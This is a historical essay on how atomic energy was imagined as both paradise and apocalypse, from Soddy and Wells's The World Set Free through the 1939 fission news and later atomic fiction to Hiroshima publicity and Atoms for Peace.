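Badash and colleagues give enough examples from respectable sources to cast doubt on Weart's view that the anxiety of these years lay "off to the side", in what he calls the adolescent world of science fiction. In 1922 the British physicist Francis Aston said that turning the hydrogen in a pint of water into helium would release enough energy to drive the liner Mauretania across the Atlantic and back at full speed. He added that if the process got out of control, all the water on earth might detonate and turn the planet into a new star, though he thought this too unlikely to take seriously. Aston was annoyed by a recent newspaper article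 that proposed suppressing such research, and compared its author to the apelike ancestors who must have grumbled about fire.

In 1927 the bishop of Ripon suggested in a sermon, not entirely seriously, that physicists and chemists should stop work for ten years, and some people agreed. The American physicist Robert Millikan was furious. In 1928 he complained that "so-called humanists" were picturing a diabolical scientist who would one day blow up the globe, and he blamed Soddy for starting the scare. Millikan believed that the creator had put "some foolproof elements into his handiwork". He had some evidence, since measurements at the time suggested that only the heaviest elements, less than one per cent of all matter, would release energy when they broke apart. His effort to rebut the idea suggests that it had spread beyond readers of pulp magazines.

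### The Invisible Ray

Films showed radium as both destructive and healing. In *The Invisible Ray* (1936), Boris Karloff plays a scientist whose mother warns him against tampering with "Secrets We Are Not Meant to Probe". He builds a projector of radium rays that can blast people or cure their illnesses, and means to use it only for good. Then he receives a dose of his own radiation, begins to glow in the dark, goes mad and kills people by touching them. Weart counts dozens of such death-ray films. He traces the theme back before radium, to people who wrote to the first X-ray researchers that it was wrong to probe the secrets of "death rays".

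The film fits Weart's argument closely in that the same device heals and kills, and the scientist himself is transformed, though into a murderer. But he threatens individuals, not the planet, and nobody builds a white city. The film is closer to the imagery of the elixir and its victims than to that of atomic paradise and doom. It also appeared eleven years after newspapers reported the dial painters' cancers and four years after Byers died, so a story about a glowing substance that cures some people and poisons others needed no ancient source, although the mother's warning sounds as if it came from one.

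It is also unclear whether such films had a separate audience. Americans bought tens of millions of cinema tickets a week in the mid-1930s, and many who watched Karloff must also have read a daily paper. Weart's finding looks more like a difference between genres, with reporters mostly writing about benefits and screenwriters needing a villain.

### The news of 1939

Hahn and Strassmann's discovery of fission gave newspapers and scientists a reason to discuss nuclear apocalypse and nuclear paradise together. Badash and colleagues studied what people wrote and said about the discovery during 1939, mainly in the United States, using laboratory notebooks, letters, newspapers, magazines and scientists' later recollections. They conclude that the possibility of a bomb was "common knowledge".

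The story reached the front page of Washington's Evening Star on 28 January, under a headline about the greatest atomic blast ever achieved, though the reporter explained that the discovery had no present significance as a power source. On 11 February, Science News Letter told readers to discount any prophecy that the experiments would blow the world to bits. As far as Badash and colleagues can tell, this was the first time anyone connected fission with explosives in print. By late April, physicists at a meeting in Washington were arguing openly about how large a hole a bomb would make. Niels Bohr said that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that fissions most easily, could destroy everything for many miles around a laboratory. Wendell Furry of Harvard agreed about the hole but called the idea of blowing up the whole world "eyewash".

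In The New York Times, the same writers expressed both hope and fear about atomic energy. Kaempffert, five years after his post office image, imagined a Martian who watches the earth's end and remarks, "Some imbecile has been annihilating matter." In May, his colleague William Laurence called uranium-235 the "philosopher's stone" that would open up vast stores of atomic energy. He also wrote that a tiny amount would blow a hole in the earth 100 miles across and wipe out New York City, ignoring the more cautious estimates that physicists had given a week earlier. The Swiss physicist Auguste Piccard said fission would be a "diabolical discovery" if the reaction could run fast, but a boon to humanity if it could only run slowly.

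This evidence gives little support to the idea that nuclear paradise and nuclear apocalypse had separate audiences. By 1939 a reader could find both, along with alchemy, in a single newspaper, and Aston's and Millikan's complaints suggest that this had been possible since the 1920s. The evidence better supports the idea that the two belonged to one image, but only where people were discussing the release of atomic energy. Laurence's philosopher's stone is just what Weart would predict, while physics alone can explain Piccard's distinction between fast and slow. The much larger body of writing about radium as a medicine rarely combined medical hopes with fears for the world. Nobody surveyed readers on the subject, so we can only guess how far they connected the two.

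Although everyone could read about the bomb, few people thought hard about it. Badash and colleagues found that scientists in 1939 hardly discussed what it would mean for their consciences, their profession or relations between countries. Nobody recorded a moral objection at the April meeting. Most scientists who refused to work on weapons did so in 1942 or later. Some editors were exceptions. C. P. Snow, the novelist who edited the British magazine Discovery, wrote that men could not be trusted with such a powerful weapon. He still concluded that there was "no ethical problem", because every large laboratory would get the same results and America had to get the bomb before Germany did.

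Most of the reasons Badash and colleagues give for this silence are practical. Separating enough uranium-235 looked almost impossible, and Bohr told colleagues in April that it would take the entire efforts of a country. Many physicists assumed that the next generation would build the bomb, if anyone did. Scientific societies thought it improper to speak out on public questions, and the Nazis seemed a greater evil than any weapon.

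This counts against the strongest version of Weart's claim that images shape events. By 1939 the picture of an exploding planet was more than thirty years old, and it had not led physicists to plan for a bomb or to refuse to work on one. Familiarity may even have made it easier to ignore, since people had so often heard that a glass of water could power an ocean liner. Weart could reply that an image affects what people feel long before it affects what they do, but then what physicists did in 1939 can't be used to test his claim.

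The physicists who acted early were thinking mostly about Germany. Around 1 February the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard asked Enrico Fermi to help keep fission research out of print so that the Nazis could not use it, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Fermi agreed in March, when experiments showed that fission releases the neutrons a chain reaction needs, but the agreement soon collapsed because a French team published anyway. Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions longer than his colleagues, since 1933, when he read Rutherford's "moonshine" remark and remembered a novel by Wells.

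## How did fiction before 1945 make destruction the road to paradise?

The novel Szilard remembered was *The World Set Free*, which Wells wrote in 1913 and published early in 1914, a few months before the First World War. Wells gave at least as much room to what comes before and after the atomic bombs as to the bombs themselves, though people usually remember the book for the bombs. Cheap atomic energy wrecks the economy, war destroys almost everything else, and a world government then turns much of the farmland into gardens.

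### From the lecture to the gardens

Wells begins with a short history of humanity as a search for outside sources of power, and he counts half the alchemists among the genuine seekers. A professor named Rufus, plainly modelled on Soddy, then lectures on radium in Edinburgh. He holds up a bottle of uranium oxide and says it contains as much energy as 160 tons of coal. That energy would blow the audience to fragments if it were released in an instant, but the right machinery could use it to light the city for a week. Rufus ends by imagining watered deserts, thawed poles and "the whole world once more Eden". A boy from the Highlands leaves in a trance, climbs the hill above the city and tells the setting sun that people will have it yet.

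The discovery comes in 1933, when a chemist called Holsten makes a speck of bismuth disintegrate into a radioactive gas, which decays in turn and finally leaves gold. The next day he wanders over Hampstead Heath with a bandaged hand, feeling like an imbecile who has given a box of loaded revolvers to a nursery. He wonders whether a secret association of wise men should guard the result until the world is ready for it, but reflects that if he burned his papers, someone else would do the same work within twenty years.

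Practical atomic engines arrive in 1953, so cheap that a car runs 37 miles for a penny. Within about three years they have ruined the world economy, and society seems about to be "smashed by its own magnificent gains". Coal mines and oil companies lose their value, and millions of workers lose their jobs. The engines also produce gold as waste, which fulfills the alchemists' old ambition and destroys the currency. Builders in London strike against an atomic riveter that would halve the number of steelworkers, and a silent column of unemployed men marches past the lit shops. Wells blames governments for having no plan to share the new wealth, and lawyers for spending their time arguing about royalties on the engine.

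War follows, and bombs destroy the Allied headquarters in Paris. A French pilot takes off before dawn to bomb Berlin. His bombs are black spheres two feet across, and his companion arms each one by biting a celluloid stud. The bombs contain Carolinum, an imaginary element. Air activates a substance called the "inducive", which makes the outer layer of the Carolinum decay. The decay releases more inducive, and the reaction spreads inwards. The bomb melts into the ground and keeps erupting like a small volcano.

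Carolinum is Soddy's radium with a faster decay. Wells gives it a half-life of 17 days, so after a year, or about 21½ half-lives, the active material would have only a three-millionth of its original power. Some eruptions in the story last for decades, which would need a much longer half-life, although Wells partly accounts for this by having the bomb's core catch fire slowly.

More bombs break the Dutch sea dykes, and the war spreads to Russia, China, Japan, India and the United States. By the spring of 1959 nearly two hundred places are burning, money has become useless and people in the cities are starving. Leblanc, the French ambassador in Washington, persuades 93 rulers, ministers, journalists and scientists to meet in a meadow at Brissago, above Lake Maggiore. Under King Egbert of England they give up their separate powers, declare a world republic and set out to seize every atom of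 Carolinum. Nobody has elected them, but Egbert expects that the governed "will show their consent by silence". The last king to hold out, in the Balkans, sends an aeroplane to bomb the council, and the council's airmen later shoot him in a barn among his remaining bombs.

The council intends only to restore the old economy, but because there is no sound money and little need for labour, it has to feed and house people without asking them to work in return. The refugee camps grow into towns. A new currency is based on units of energy instead of gold. Eventually less than one per cent of the population produces all the world's food, farming associations turn their spare fields into public gardens, and most people are artists.

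### What Wells added to Soddy

In his dedication, Wells acknowledged that he owed long passages to the eleventh chapter of Soddy's *The Interpretation of Radium*. Scientific American's *H. G. Wells Envisions Atomic Bomb 30 Years ahead of Time* (1914) also traces the bomb to Soddy, and says Wells describes it so definitely that he "almost convinces one it exists". Wells also took the coal from Soddy, probably from a corrected edition.

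Wells changed the passages he borrowed from Soddy by having Rufus move Eden from the remote past to the future and leave out the mistake that ended it. The only trace of the lost race is the phrase "once more." Wells then puts the disaster back into the story, but places it before Eden instead of after. This is the order in alchemy and the Book of Revelation, where ruin prepares the way for perfection.

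Wells also explained how destruction could lead to paradise, and his main addition was politics. In 1909 Soddy had written as if the energy would bring abundance more or less by itself. In the novel, the energy and most of the machines are the same before and after the war. Before it, they make a few people rich and millions destitute, and afterwards they feed everyone. The difference is the new government, and Wells uses the bombs to bring it about.

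Part of Wells's explanation doesn't depend on people becoming wiser. The bombs burn capitals and parliaments and wipe out credit, so the old order has little left to defend. They also make attack so much easier than defence that no state can protect its own people. The hungry survivors will follow anyone who feeds them, and Wells writes that the council's orders came with "the best of all credentials, rations".

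He also claims that catastrophe made people saner. He calls this a "moral shock" and likens such changes to religious conversion. He describes people afterwards as "nascent", a word chemists used for an element just released from a compound and therefore unusually ready to combine. Society here behaves like matter in an alchemist's crucible, which is the novel's strongest support for Weart's thesis. But the shock did not determine what people did once it had loosened them from their habits. Wells adds that they were ready for new ties "for good or evil", and the Balkan king might have led everyone back into the old evils if his bombs had hit their target.

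Wells never settles whether the bombs were needed to reach paradise or only brought it sooner. Karenin, a dying educator whose conversations fill the last chapter, supposes that they were needed, because nothing less violent could have freed the world from its old institutions. But the narrator has already said that without the bombs, responsible people would still have conferred about the same problems, only more slowly and less formally.

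Wells's paradise is also not quite finished. It keeps improving, so it can never be the final state that believers in a millennium expect. On the evening the council proclaims the world republic, the American president suggests restarting the calendar from that day, but Egbert has suffered too many anniversaries and talks him out of it. Karenin lives in pain and dies after an operation. He tells his visitors that man "lives in the dawn for ever", and looks forward to journeys into space and the remodelling of the human body.

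Wells had already written about both paradise and destruction without using atomic energy. In *In the Days of the Comet* (1906), gas from a comet makes everybody reasonable overnight and a better society follows. In *The War in the Air* (1908), bombing from airships and aeroplanes brings civilization down, and nobody rebuilds it. Radium gave him a new cause for both. This fits Weart's view that people attached older images to atomic energy, but it weakens Weart's case for giving transmutation a special place, since a comet had worked just as well in Wells's fiction.

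### Did disaster make people saner?

The war that began in August 1914 tested the idea much sooner than Wells had expected. According to Sclove, he thought at first that it had vindicated his prophecy, and he wrote propaganda calling it "The War That Will End War", which he later regretted. By 1921, when he added a preface to the novel, he had grown doubtful. He congratulated himself on predicting several details of the opening campaign, but the conference of reformed rulers had not taken place. Instead there was a "poor little League of (Allied) Nations" in Geneva, without the United States, Russia or most of the world's subject peoples.

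Wells suggested that perhaps the disaster had not been vast or swift enough to cause the necessary moral shock, or that people get used to anything. They had taken growing prosperity for granted before the war, and now they were getting used to a steady slide towards disintegration.

The first explanation would let no real disaster count against his theory, because if a war that killed millions did not make people sane, he could always reply that a bigger one would have. The second weakens the theory more, because people can get used to very large disasters too. Wells admitted this when he wrote that "the most flaming and thunderous of lessons pale into disregard". He still believed that science had made separate sovereign states impossible, and he still hoped for what he called an outbreak of creative sanity, but he saw few signs of one. Only the labour movement had any conception of world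 government, and he warned that a revolution might be long and bloody and achieve only destruction.

Soddy had come to doubt it earlier. Sclove thinks that he found Wells's atomic war plausible but "tacitly" rejected the utopia that follows it. Soddy praised the novel, and according to *The Influence of Science Fiction on Science*, which relies on Wikipedia here, he praised it again in his economics book *Wealth, Virtual Wealth and Debt*. Sclove infers the disagreement indirectly, from the 1915 Aberdeen talk in which Soddy denied that any weapon would end war by itself. Wells's rulers come to their senses after the bombs have fallen, whereas Soddy wanted people to think the problem through before anyone knew how to make such a bomb.

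He applied this to himself, accepting in his Nobel speech a share of responsibility for "the catastrophe which has recently engulfed the world". He spent much of the following decades on monetary reform, trying to discover why useful inventions had produced misery and war. The first half of Wells's novel, where abundance causes a slump, raises the same question.

### Stories without a garden

Writers could imagine atomic doom without Wells. In Robert Cromie's *The Crack of Doom* (1895), a group plots to "undo creation" with an atomic device. New York Review of Science Fiction's *Beyond “Deadline”* (2017) includes the novel in a short history of atomic weapons in fiction. It came out a year before Becquerel discovered radioactivity, which is good evidence for Weart's claim that the images came before the technology, at least for the fearful images. Later writers mostly kept Wells's idea of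 an immense hidden power but disagreed with his ending.

The Czech writer Karel Čapek came close to parodying the idea that destruction leads to paradise. In *The Absolute at Large* (1922), a new machine provides almost free power by consuming matter completely, but this also releases the God inside the matter. Factories begin to run by themselves and produce huge quantities of goods that nobody distributes, while rival believers fight a world war. As in Wells, plenty leads to ruin, but the only improvement that follows is that a few people eating sausages in a pub agree to be more tolerant.

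Čapek's *Krakatit* (1924) is darker. A chemist named Prokop invents an enormously powerful explosive and spends much of the story feverish or half delirious, while arms makers and revolutionaries try to get it from him. One of them offers him mastery of the world. A former fellow student works out how to make the explosive, and the factory where he is working blows up. At the end Prokop meets an old man, who may be God and who tells him that he wanted to do things that were too great and will now do small ones. The explosive brings ruin instead of paradise, and Čapek finds the fault in the wish for total power, whatever a person means to do with it.

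In *Wings over Europe*, a 1928 play by Robert Nichols and Maurice Browne, the threat of atomic destruction is enough to force governments to negotiate, whereas in Wells it took the burning of two hundred cities. Francis Lightfoot, a young scientist, tells the British cabinet that he can control the energy of the atom and invites the ministers to plan a new world with it. They are appalled and want him to suppress the discovery. When he responds by threatening destruction, one of them shoots him dead. The ministers then hear that an international league of scientists has made the same discovery and has aircraft carrying atomic bombs over the world's capitals. The play ends without showing whether paradise follows.

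Robert Heinlein wrote two stories for the American magazine *Astounding Science-Fiction* after the discovery of fission. In "Blowups Happen" (1940), an atomic power plant supplies energy the country badly needs, but its engineers are breaking down because they know it might explode. An astronomer argues that the Moon's craters are the remains of a civilization whose own power plants blew up. This civilization closely resembles Soddy's lost race, including its mistake, though Heinlein need not have read about that race. Heinlein's solution is technical. Some of the staff discover a fuel for atomic rockets, and the company agrees under pressure to move the plant into space. People keep their plentiful energy and accept a continuing danger of ruin, which the distance reduces.

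"Solution Unsatisfactory" (1941) could almost be a reply to Wells. American researchers develop a deadly radioactive dust, and the British use it to kill everyone in Berlin. The war in Europe ends, and the United States orders the rest of the world to disarm. After a short war with a Eurasian rival, an international patrol takes charge of the dust, with pilots who never serve over their own countries. Its commander, Colonel Manning, becomes dictator of the world because he can't trust politicians with such a weapon.

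This is broadly the Brissago council again, with self-appointed rulers, an air force and a monopoly of the decisive weapon. Wells could trust his rulers because the bombs had humbled them, whereas Heinlein's narrator trusts Manning but doubts that his successors will be as honest. In Heinlein's story, control requires ruin and brings only the absence of war, for as long as the right man is in charge.

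Hope has almost disappeared by the time of Cleve Cartmill's "Deadline", in the March 1944 issue of *Astounding*. An agent of the "Seilla" lands behind the lines of the "Sixa" (Allies and Axis, spelled backwards) to destroy an atomic bomb. According to the New York Review of Science Fiction, Cartmill suggested a story about a super-bomb, and *Astounding*'s editor, John W. Campbell, supplied the plot and the physics by letter. Campbell wrote that the explosion might set off the surrounding matter and blow a piece of continent off the planet, the same fear that Rutherford had joked about forty years earlier. The hero's only aim is to prevent the destruction, and if he succeeds, the world stays as it was.

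Because of the story, a counter-intelligence officer visited Campbell's office. In June 1943 the US Office of Censorship had asked 13,000 newspapers, as well as radio stations, to avoid mentioning atomic energy, but it had overlooked fiction. Investigators watched Cartmill's mail and had his postman question him about the story. The people they interviewed assured them that all the science in it was public, but an intelligence officer at Oak Ridge, where the government was producing uranium for the bomb, still objected to having it all collected in one place. In April 1945 the censors also asked for the *Superman* newspaper strip, in which the hero had just walked smiling out of a cyclotron, to stop referring to atomic energy. The officials were concerned about uranium and isotopes, not exploding planets, which anyone had been able to read about for decades.

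None of these later stories ends in paradise, but they are mostly famous ones, and a more representative sample might look different. In Arthur Train and Robert Wood's *The Man Who Rocked the Earth*, which began as a magazine serial in late 1914, an inventor with an atomic ray does frighten the warring nations into peace. Still, the stories show that a plot about atomic doom didn't need an atomic paradise. Writers could leave the paradise out or reduce it to a reliable electricity supply.

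### Wells and the bomb scientists

Szilard already knew Wells when he came to this novel. Powell's *Chapter 1 Moonshine*, an extract from Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb, describes Szilard's trip to London in 1929 to bid for the Central European rights to Wells's books. Szilard had also picked up the phrase "open conspiracy" from Wells, and he used it on and off for the rest of his life. By it Wells meant a public alliance of scientifically minded industrialists and financiers who would set up a world republic, which is roughly the Brissago council without the war.

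Szilard read *The World Set Free* in about 1932, according to a passage by Richard Garwin quoted in *The Influence of Science Fiction on Science*. In *England 1933* (1967), a typescript of his recollections, Szilard calls it one of the last books he read before leaving Berlin and adds that it didn't occur to him that the prophecy might come true. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* mentions other influences, including his tendency to take remarks like Rutherford's "moonshine" as a challenge and his conversations with a friend, Otto Mandl, which had led him to think about using nuclear energy to power space travel. Chemistry World's *Triggering a nuclear chain reaction* goes further and attributes the idea to a rich exchange between disciplines.

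Szilard can't have taken the physics from Wells. His idea depended on the neutron, which James Chadwick identified only in 1932. Szilard was looking for an element that would emit two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, and the novel has no such element. Its inducive does spread through Carolinum by releasing more of itself, which sounds a little like a chain reaction.

There is better evidence that Wells affected what Szilard did with the idea. Szilard took out a British patent on the chain reaction and insisted on keeping it secret. He said he understood what such a reaction would mean "because I had read H.G. Wells". BestRef's *The World Set Free (Spanish Wikipedia)* traces the remark to a volume published in 1968. This does not contradict his other statement, since he could have read the book as a fantasy and recalled it later, when he had a reason to take it seriously. But the remark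 was published more than thirty years after the events it describes, when everyone knew about Hiroshima.

A letter Szilard wrote in March 1934 is more reliable. He sent some pages of the novel to Hugo Hirst, the head of Britain's General Electric Company, and recommended the opening paragraphs of the chapter on the new source of energy. The writers, he remarked, might prove better than the scientists at forecasting industrial uses, but he found the rest of the book, including the part where the bombs bring about the better world, rather boring. So Szilard used the promise of industrial power to interest a businessman, and later gave the danger of bombs as his reason for secrecy.

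There is much less evidence about the other bomb scientists. Sclove states in a single sentence that many of them had read the novel and that it influenced them in various ways. The first claim is easy to believe, because Wells was one of the most widely read authors of the time. The second is hard to test, because a physicist could have taken from the same book a reason to publish, to keep quiet or to build the bomb first. Holsten considered secrecy and decided that it was pointless, but Szilard assigned his patent to the British Admiralty in 1936 so that it could be kept secret.

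## Why did the bomb bring promises of plenty along with fear of extinction?

On 6 August 1945, sixteen hours after an American aeroplane bombed Hiroshima, the White House released a statement by President Truman, which TCC's *Oppenheimer and the Atomic Bomb* reproduces in full. Truman announced that one bomb had more power than 20,000 tons of TNT, and he threatened the Japanese with "a rain of ruin from the air". He gave only three cautious sentences to peaceful uses. Atomic energy might one day supplement coal, oil and falling water, but it could not yet compete with them, and a long period of research would have to come first.

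Truman kept the grand language for the weapon, calling it "a harnessing of the basic power of the universe" and the force from which the sun draws its power. Physicists already knew that the sun joins light nuclei, whereas the Hiroshima bomb split heavy ones. Truman's wording treated the two reactions as one power behind everything, much as Soddy had done when he called energy the life of the physical universe.

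*Making (Common) Sense of the Bomb in the First Nuclear War* (Farrell, 1995) credits this language to William Laurence, the New York Times reporter who had called uranium-235 the philosopher's stone in 1939. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, hired Laurence in 1945 to write publicity for it, and in May Laurence drafted a radio address for Truman. But according to the Nuclear Museum, Groves did not approve the draft, and the job went to Arthur Page, a vice-president of the telephone company AT&T. The museum's account fits the text better, because Laurence is unlikely to have told the country that atomic power could not compete with coal. In "The Atom Gives Up", published in September 1940, he had compared atomic scientists to Columbus and written of "the Promised Land of Atomic Energy". The article was accurate enough about the physics to worry Groves, who ordered libraries in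 1943 to report anyone who borrowed it. According to the museum, one reader, Edward Adler, became a suspect because he wanted to learn about gaseous diffusion, a way of separating uranium.

Laurence wrote most of what Americans read next. In *The Week of the Atom Bomb*, Wellerstein (2012) collected 38 newspaper front pages from 6 to 10 August. The headlines differed, but the stories were almost identical because Laurence had written nearly all of them and the Army had handed them out. Independent reporting began only after 12 August, when the government published a technical account of the project. The stories are therefore poor evidence of what journalists at the 38 papers thought. The headlines and drawings are better evidence because local editors or news agencies chose them, and Wellerstein sees exaltation mixed with anxiety in them from the start. One widely printed map marked five areas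 of Japan where a thousand bombs each would destroy virtually all life. A Tennessee paper showed a bomb exploding under the Empire State Building to explain that one pound of uranium-235 could wipe out New York.

Laurence had also watched the first test explosion, in the New Mexico desert before dawn on 16 July. He wrote that it was "full of great promise and great foreboding" and that he felt present at the moment of Creation. George Kistiakowsky, a chemist on the project, told him that in the last millisecond of the earth's existence the last human would see what they had just seen. The two witnesses compared the same flash to the beginning and the end of the world, which looks like strong evidence for Weart's thesis. But Genesis and the Apocalypse are also the obvious comparisons for anyone raised on the Bible who sees a light like that, and neither man mentioned paradise.

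### Forecasts from before the bomb

Many of the promises made after the bomb had been in print before it. R. M. Langer, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, published "Fast New World" in the magazine *Collier's* in July 1940. He forecast "unparalleled richness and opportunity for all", with class distinctions becoming relics and war becoming obsolete because nobody would be short of anything. "This is not visionary," he assured readers. He wrote a similar piece, "The Miracle of U-235", for *Popular Mechanics* in January 1941. When the same magazine ran "Atomic Bomb for War / Atomic Bomb for Peace" in October 1945, the writer referred readers back to Langer's article (JF Ptak Science Books, 2015).

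The ideas behind the postwar promises predate Hiroshima, although people often describe those promises as a reaction to it. In University of Houston's *Nuclear Power*, the engineer John Lienhard writes that once Americans saw what they had done, they frantically tried to turn the conversation back to civilian power. The historian Paul Boyer's compensation thesis is a more careful version of this idea. Terror and guilt may explain why editors wanted such articles in the autumn of 1945, but they can't explain the source of their content, since Langer wrote before the bomb existed. Farrell connects Langer's piece with the Depression, when a tenth of Americans were still out of work, and with the 1939 World's Fair in New York, where a final exhibit included the question of whether atomic power would liberate gigantic new forces for man's use.

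In *Atomic Energy in the Coming Era* (1945), published within months of the bombing, the science writer David Dietz promised that drivers would travel for a year on a pellet of atomic fuel the size of a vitamin pill. His estimate of the energy was about right. A gram of uranium-235, which is much smaller than a vitamin pill, releases about 80 billion joules when all of it fissions, roughly as much as burning 600 US gallons of petrol. The difficulty, as with Soddy's bottle of uranium oxide, was getting the energy out. A chain reaction needs far more than a gram of fuel in one place, and anyone sitting near a working reactor needs heavy shielding.

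Older comparisons had been less accurate. According to The Conversation's *Even before Hiroshima, people knew the atomic bomb*, the British physicist William Crookes said the energy in a gram of radium could lift the whole British navy several thousand feet. The navy's ships then weighed roughly a million and a half tons, so by Curie's measurements the gram would have lifted them about two feet. The newspaper in Tennessee returned to the theme in August 1945 with a more accurate drawing, which showed a whole fleet destroyed.

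Laurence went on promising "the conquering of disease, the postponement of old age and the prolongation of life", as Lienhard quotes him. These are almost exactly the benefits once expected of the elixir of life, and Laurence was promising them some fifteen years after Eben Byers drank his radium water. He also foresaw sightseeing rockets to the Moon and Mars. Hugo Gernsback, the publisher who had founded the first science-fiction magazine, saw the bomb as the start of "an entirely new era in man's history". The advances he expected from it in *Atomic Energy and Radio* (1945) included briefcase-sized broadcasting stations and wrist radios.

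Not every scientist shared this optimism. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, pointed out serious technical problems with civilian power, and the physicist Luis Alvarez said that flying a plane on atomic energy would be doing "an easy thing the hard way".

Fear got into print just as quickly and sold just as easily. Washington State University's *The Atomic Age* (2016) describes a paperback that collected popular articles, both fearful and exhilarated, and reached newsstands before the end of August 1945. The January 1946 cover of *Picture News*, a comic sold to children, returned to the idea in Rutherford's 1903 laboratory joke. It asked whether the atom would blow the world apart and had George Bernard Shaw answer that it was likely.

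Farrell quotes Weart's explanation for all this repetition, that people could understand the news only "in terms of what they already had in their heads". A report in TIME that autumn supports Weart, but the ideas it describes came mostly from people's jobs or political programmes. General Marshall had concluded from the bomb that the country would need large ground forces, General Arnold that aircraft mattered most, and Admiral Nimitz that sea power had gained new importance. Isolationists wanted more bombs and internationalists wanted a world state. TIME called atomic power new oats "for every old hobby". Alchemy may have supplied some of the imagery, but a general didn't need it to find the bomb significant.

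### Two roads

Within a few weeks, writers had settled on the image of humanity at a crossroads to express both the promise of plenty and the fear of extinction. The image recurs often enough in magazines of the period that the historian Dick van Lente uses it as a standard example of a nuclear metaphor in *The Nuclear Age in Popular Media* (2012).

The idea that atomic energy will bring either paradise or apocalypse depends on three assumptions. The same power must be capable of both, because otherwise people could keep the useful part and drop the rest. Both outcomes must be extreme. And people must be able to choose between them, so that they can reach Wells's gardens without his two hundred burning places.

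People who presented the future as a choice between extinction and plenty did not have to show that these were the only possibilities. The world could also keep its bombs, avoid using them and buy somewhat expensive electricity from reactors, which is much closer to what happened. But that prospect would have made a poor case for urgent action, and the people who most often presented the starker choice wanted action.

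In November 1945, atomic scientists who had worked on the Manhattan Project founded a federation to educate the public about atomic energy. Many of its supporters wanted international control of the bomb or an outright world government. Borremans's *Atomic Imagery and Its Characterization* draws on Boyer and Weart to describe how deliberately the scientists used fear. The chemist Harold Urey put his name to a *Collier's* article called "I'm a Frightened Man", which the journalist Michael Amrine had written. It opens, "I write this to frighten you." Robert Hutchins, the president of the University of Chicago, had already given this method its slogan in a radio discussion on 12 August, when he spoke of "the good news of damnation". The idea was that belief in atomic war might lead people to agree to be governed together, much as belief in hell might make them behave better.

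The scientists hoped that a good enough description of atomic war would produce the moral shock Wells had imagined, without the war itself.

Conditions favoured them at first. On the day of Hutchins's broadcast, the radio commentator Edward R. Murrow said that hardly any war had left the victors with "such a sense of uncertainty and fear". Journalists had their own reasons to help. In November, *Life* magazine's "The 36-Hour War" imagined an attack that killed ten million Americans. The United States wins, and the last drawing shows technicians testing the rubble of New York for radioactivity in front of the stone lions outside the public library. Still, Farrell cites polls in which 85 per cent of Americans approved of the bombing of Japan, and most of them probably thought of the bomb first as the weapon that had ended the war. Fear was widespread, but it was not the only thing people felt,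 or even the main thing.

The scientists had hopes as well as fears. At the Chicago laboratory during the war, some talked so enthusiastically about peaceful uses that a colleague warned them not to sound "like magazine ads for postwar plastics". Eugene Rabinowitch and two others told readers of *Life* that scientists had a duty to warn mankind until it understood the new world's "perils as well as its wonders". Describing the wonders was also useful to campaigners, because a country that faced only danger might just want to suppress the bomb, or to have more bombs than anyone else. The promise of great wealth gave it a reason to manage atomic energy under some common authority.

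The campaign failed in its main aim. At the United Nations in 1946, American and Soviet negotiators could not agree on how to inspect each other or who should disarm first, and by about 1947 the scientists' strategy was losing momentum. Some critics had warned that frightening people too often would make them numb or cynical. Meanwhile, people with different aims were taking up the promise of plenty.

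### The friendly atom

The US government set up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run both weapons and civilian research, and the commission wanted the public to think about more than weapons. In 1948, one of its officials at Oak Ridge, where factories had enriched uranium for the bomb, asked General Electric to make a comic. Awesome Stories describes the result, *Adventures Inside the Atom*. General Electric, which manufactured reactors and had its own interest in the subject, made a cartoon film, *A is for Atom*, five years later. More than twelve million people saw it in three years, according to the National Film Preservation Foundation's *A is for Atom*. At the end of the film, an atomic giant stands astride the earth while the narrator says that the future depends on man's wisdom and on "his firmness in the use of that power".

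Publicity like this could connect the promise with the bomb in two ways. In General Electric's film, the same giant can serve or destroy, depending on human wisdom. The single-image thesis requires this kind of argument, in which one power can do both. Other publicity offered a good atom to replace the bad one, in the hope that people would think about medicine instead of Hiroshima. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the promised benefit depends on the same property that makes the bomb dangerous.

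In February 1953, British Paramount News combined fear and promise in a newsreel of about three minutes, *Atom Power. First Decade. What It Means to You*, using pictures that American security officials had just released. The script, which survives in Learning on Screen's *Atom Power First Decade*, begins with infantrymen watching an atomic test. The commentator then reminds viewers that a force developed for war "can be a blessing in peace". He says that the cloud over Hiroshima killed 80,000 people, but that today "behind the mushroom" scientists are working on disease, industry, ships and aircraft.

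The word "behind" makes the cloud a screen that hides the good atom, and it implies that the hospitals and power stations on the other side have little to do with the explosion. But the commentator soon connects them. He says that an experimental reactor at Los Alamos produces a controlled nuclear reaction, just as the bomb is an uncontrolled one. He also describes the work at Harwell, the British research centre, as a single activity with three branches: medical isotopes, material for bombs and atomic power. In this account the blessing and the deaths come from one source, and the explanation is the physical one Auguste Piccard offered in 1939, when he distinguished fast reactions from slow ones.

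The script includes a claim that atomic power was already as cheap as power from coal, though no atomic power station existed at the time. Truman had been more accurate in 1945, when he had much less information.

In a speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower turned these scattered efforts into a policy that became known as Atoms for Peace. He proposed that countries with nuclear material each contribute some of it to a new UN agency, which would distribute it for civilian use. According to Van Lente, the proposal was meant to calm public fears, tie up material that might otherwise go into weapons, and prolong American leadership in a field where the United States had lost its monopoly.

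The scheme took literally the idea that one power could serve both war and peace. A kilogram of enriched uranium can fuel a reactor or help make a bomb, so any kilogram in the fund was one that nobody could put in a warhead. Eisenhower spoke of handing the weapon to people who would know how to strip off its military casing and adapt it to the arts of peace. The exchange was literal, but it echoed the biblical image of swords beaten into ploughshares, which magazine writers of the time were fond of. The uranium's dual use also made the scheme risky, because a country could turn its civilian material back into a weapon.

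The campaign that followed was less strict about the connection. A chapter in *Climate Change Denial and Public Relations* (Almiron and Xifra, 2020) calls the speech the first step in a massive public relations effort, mostly by American politicians, to redeem "the original nuclear sin". The chapter's writers are severe critics of the nuclear industry and hardly allow for people who sincerely believed in reactors. Van Lente mentions a practical argument that their account of the campaign's origins plays down. Western countries depended on oil and coal that people expected to run short, and the interruption of oil shipments during the Suez crisis of 1956 made this argument much more convincing.

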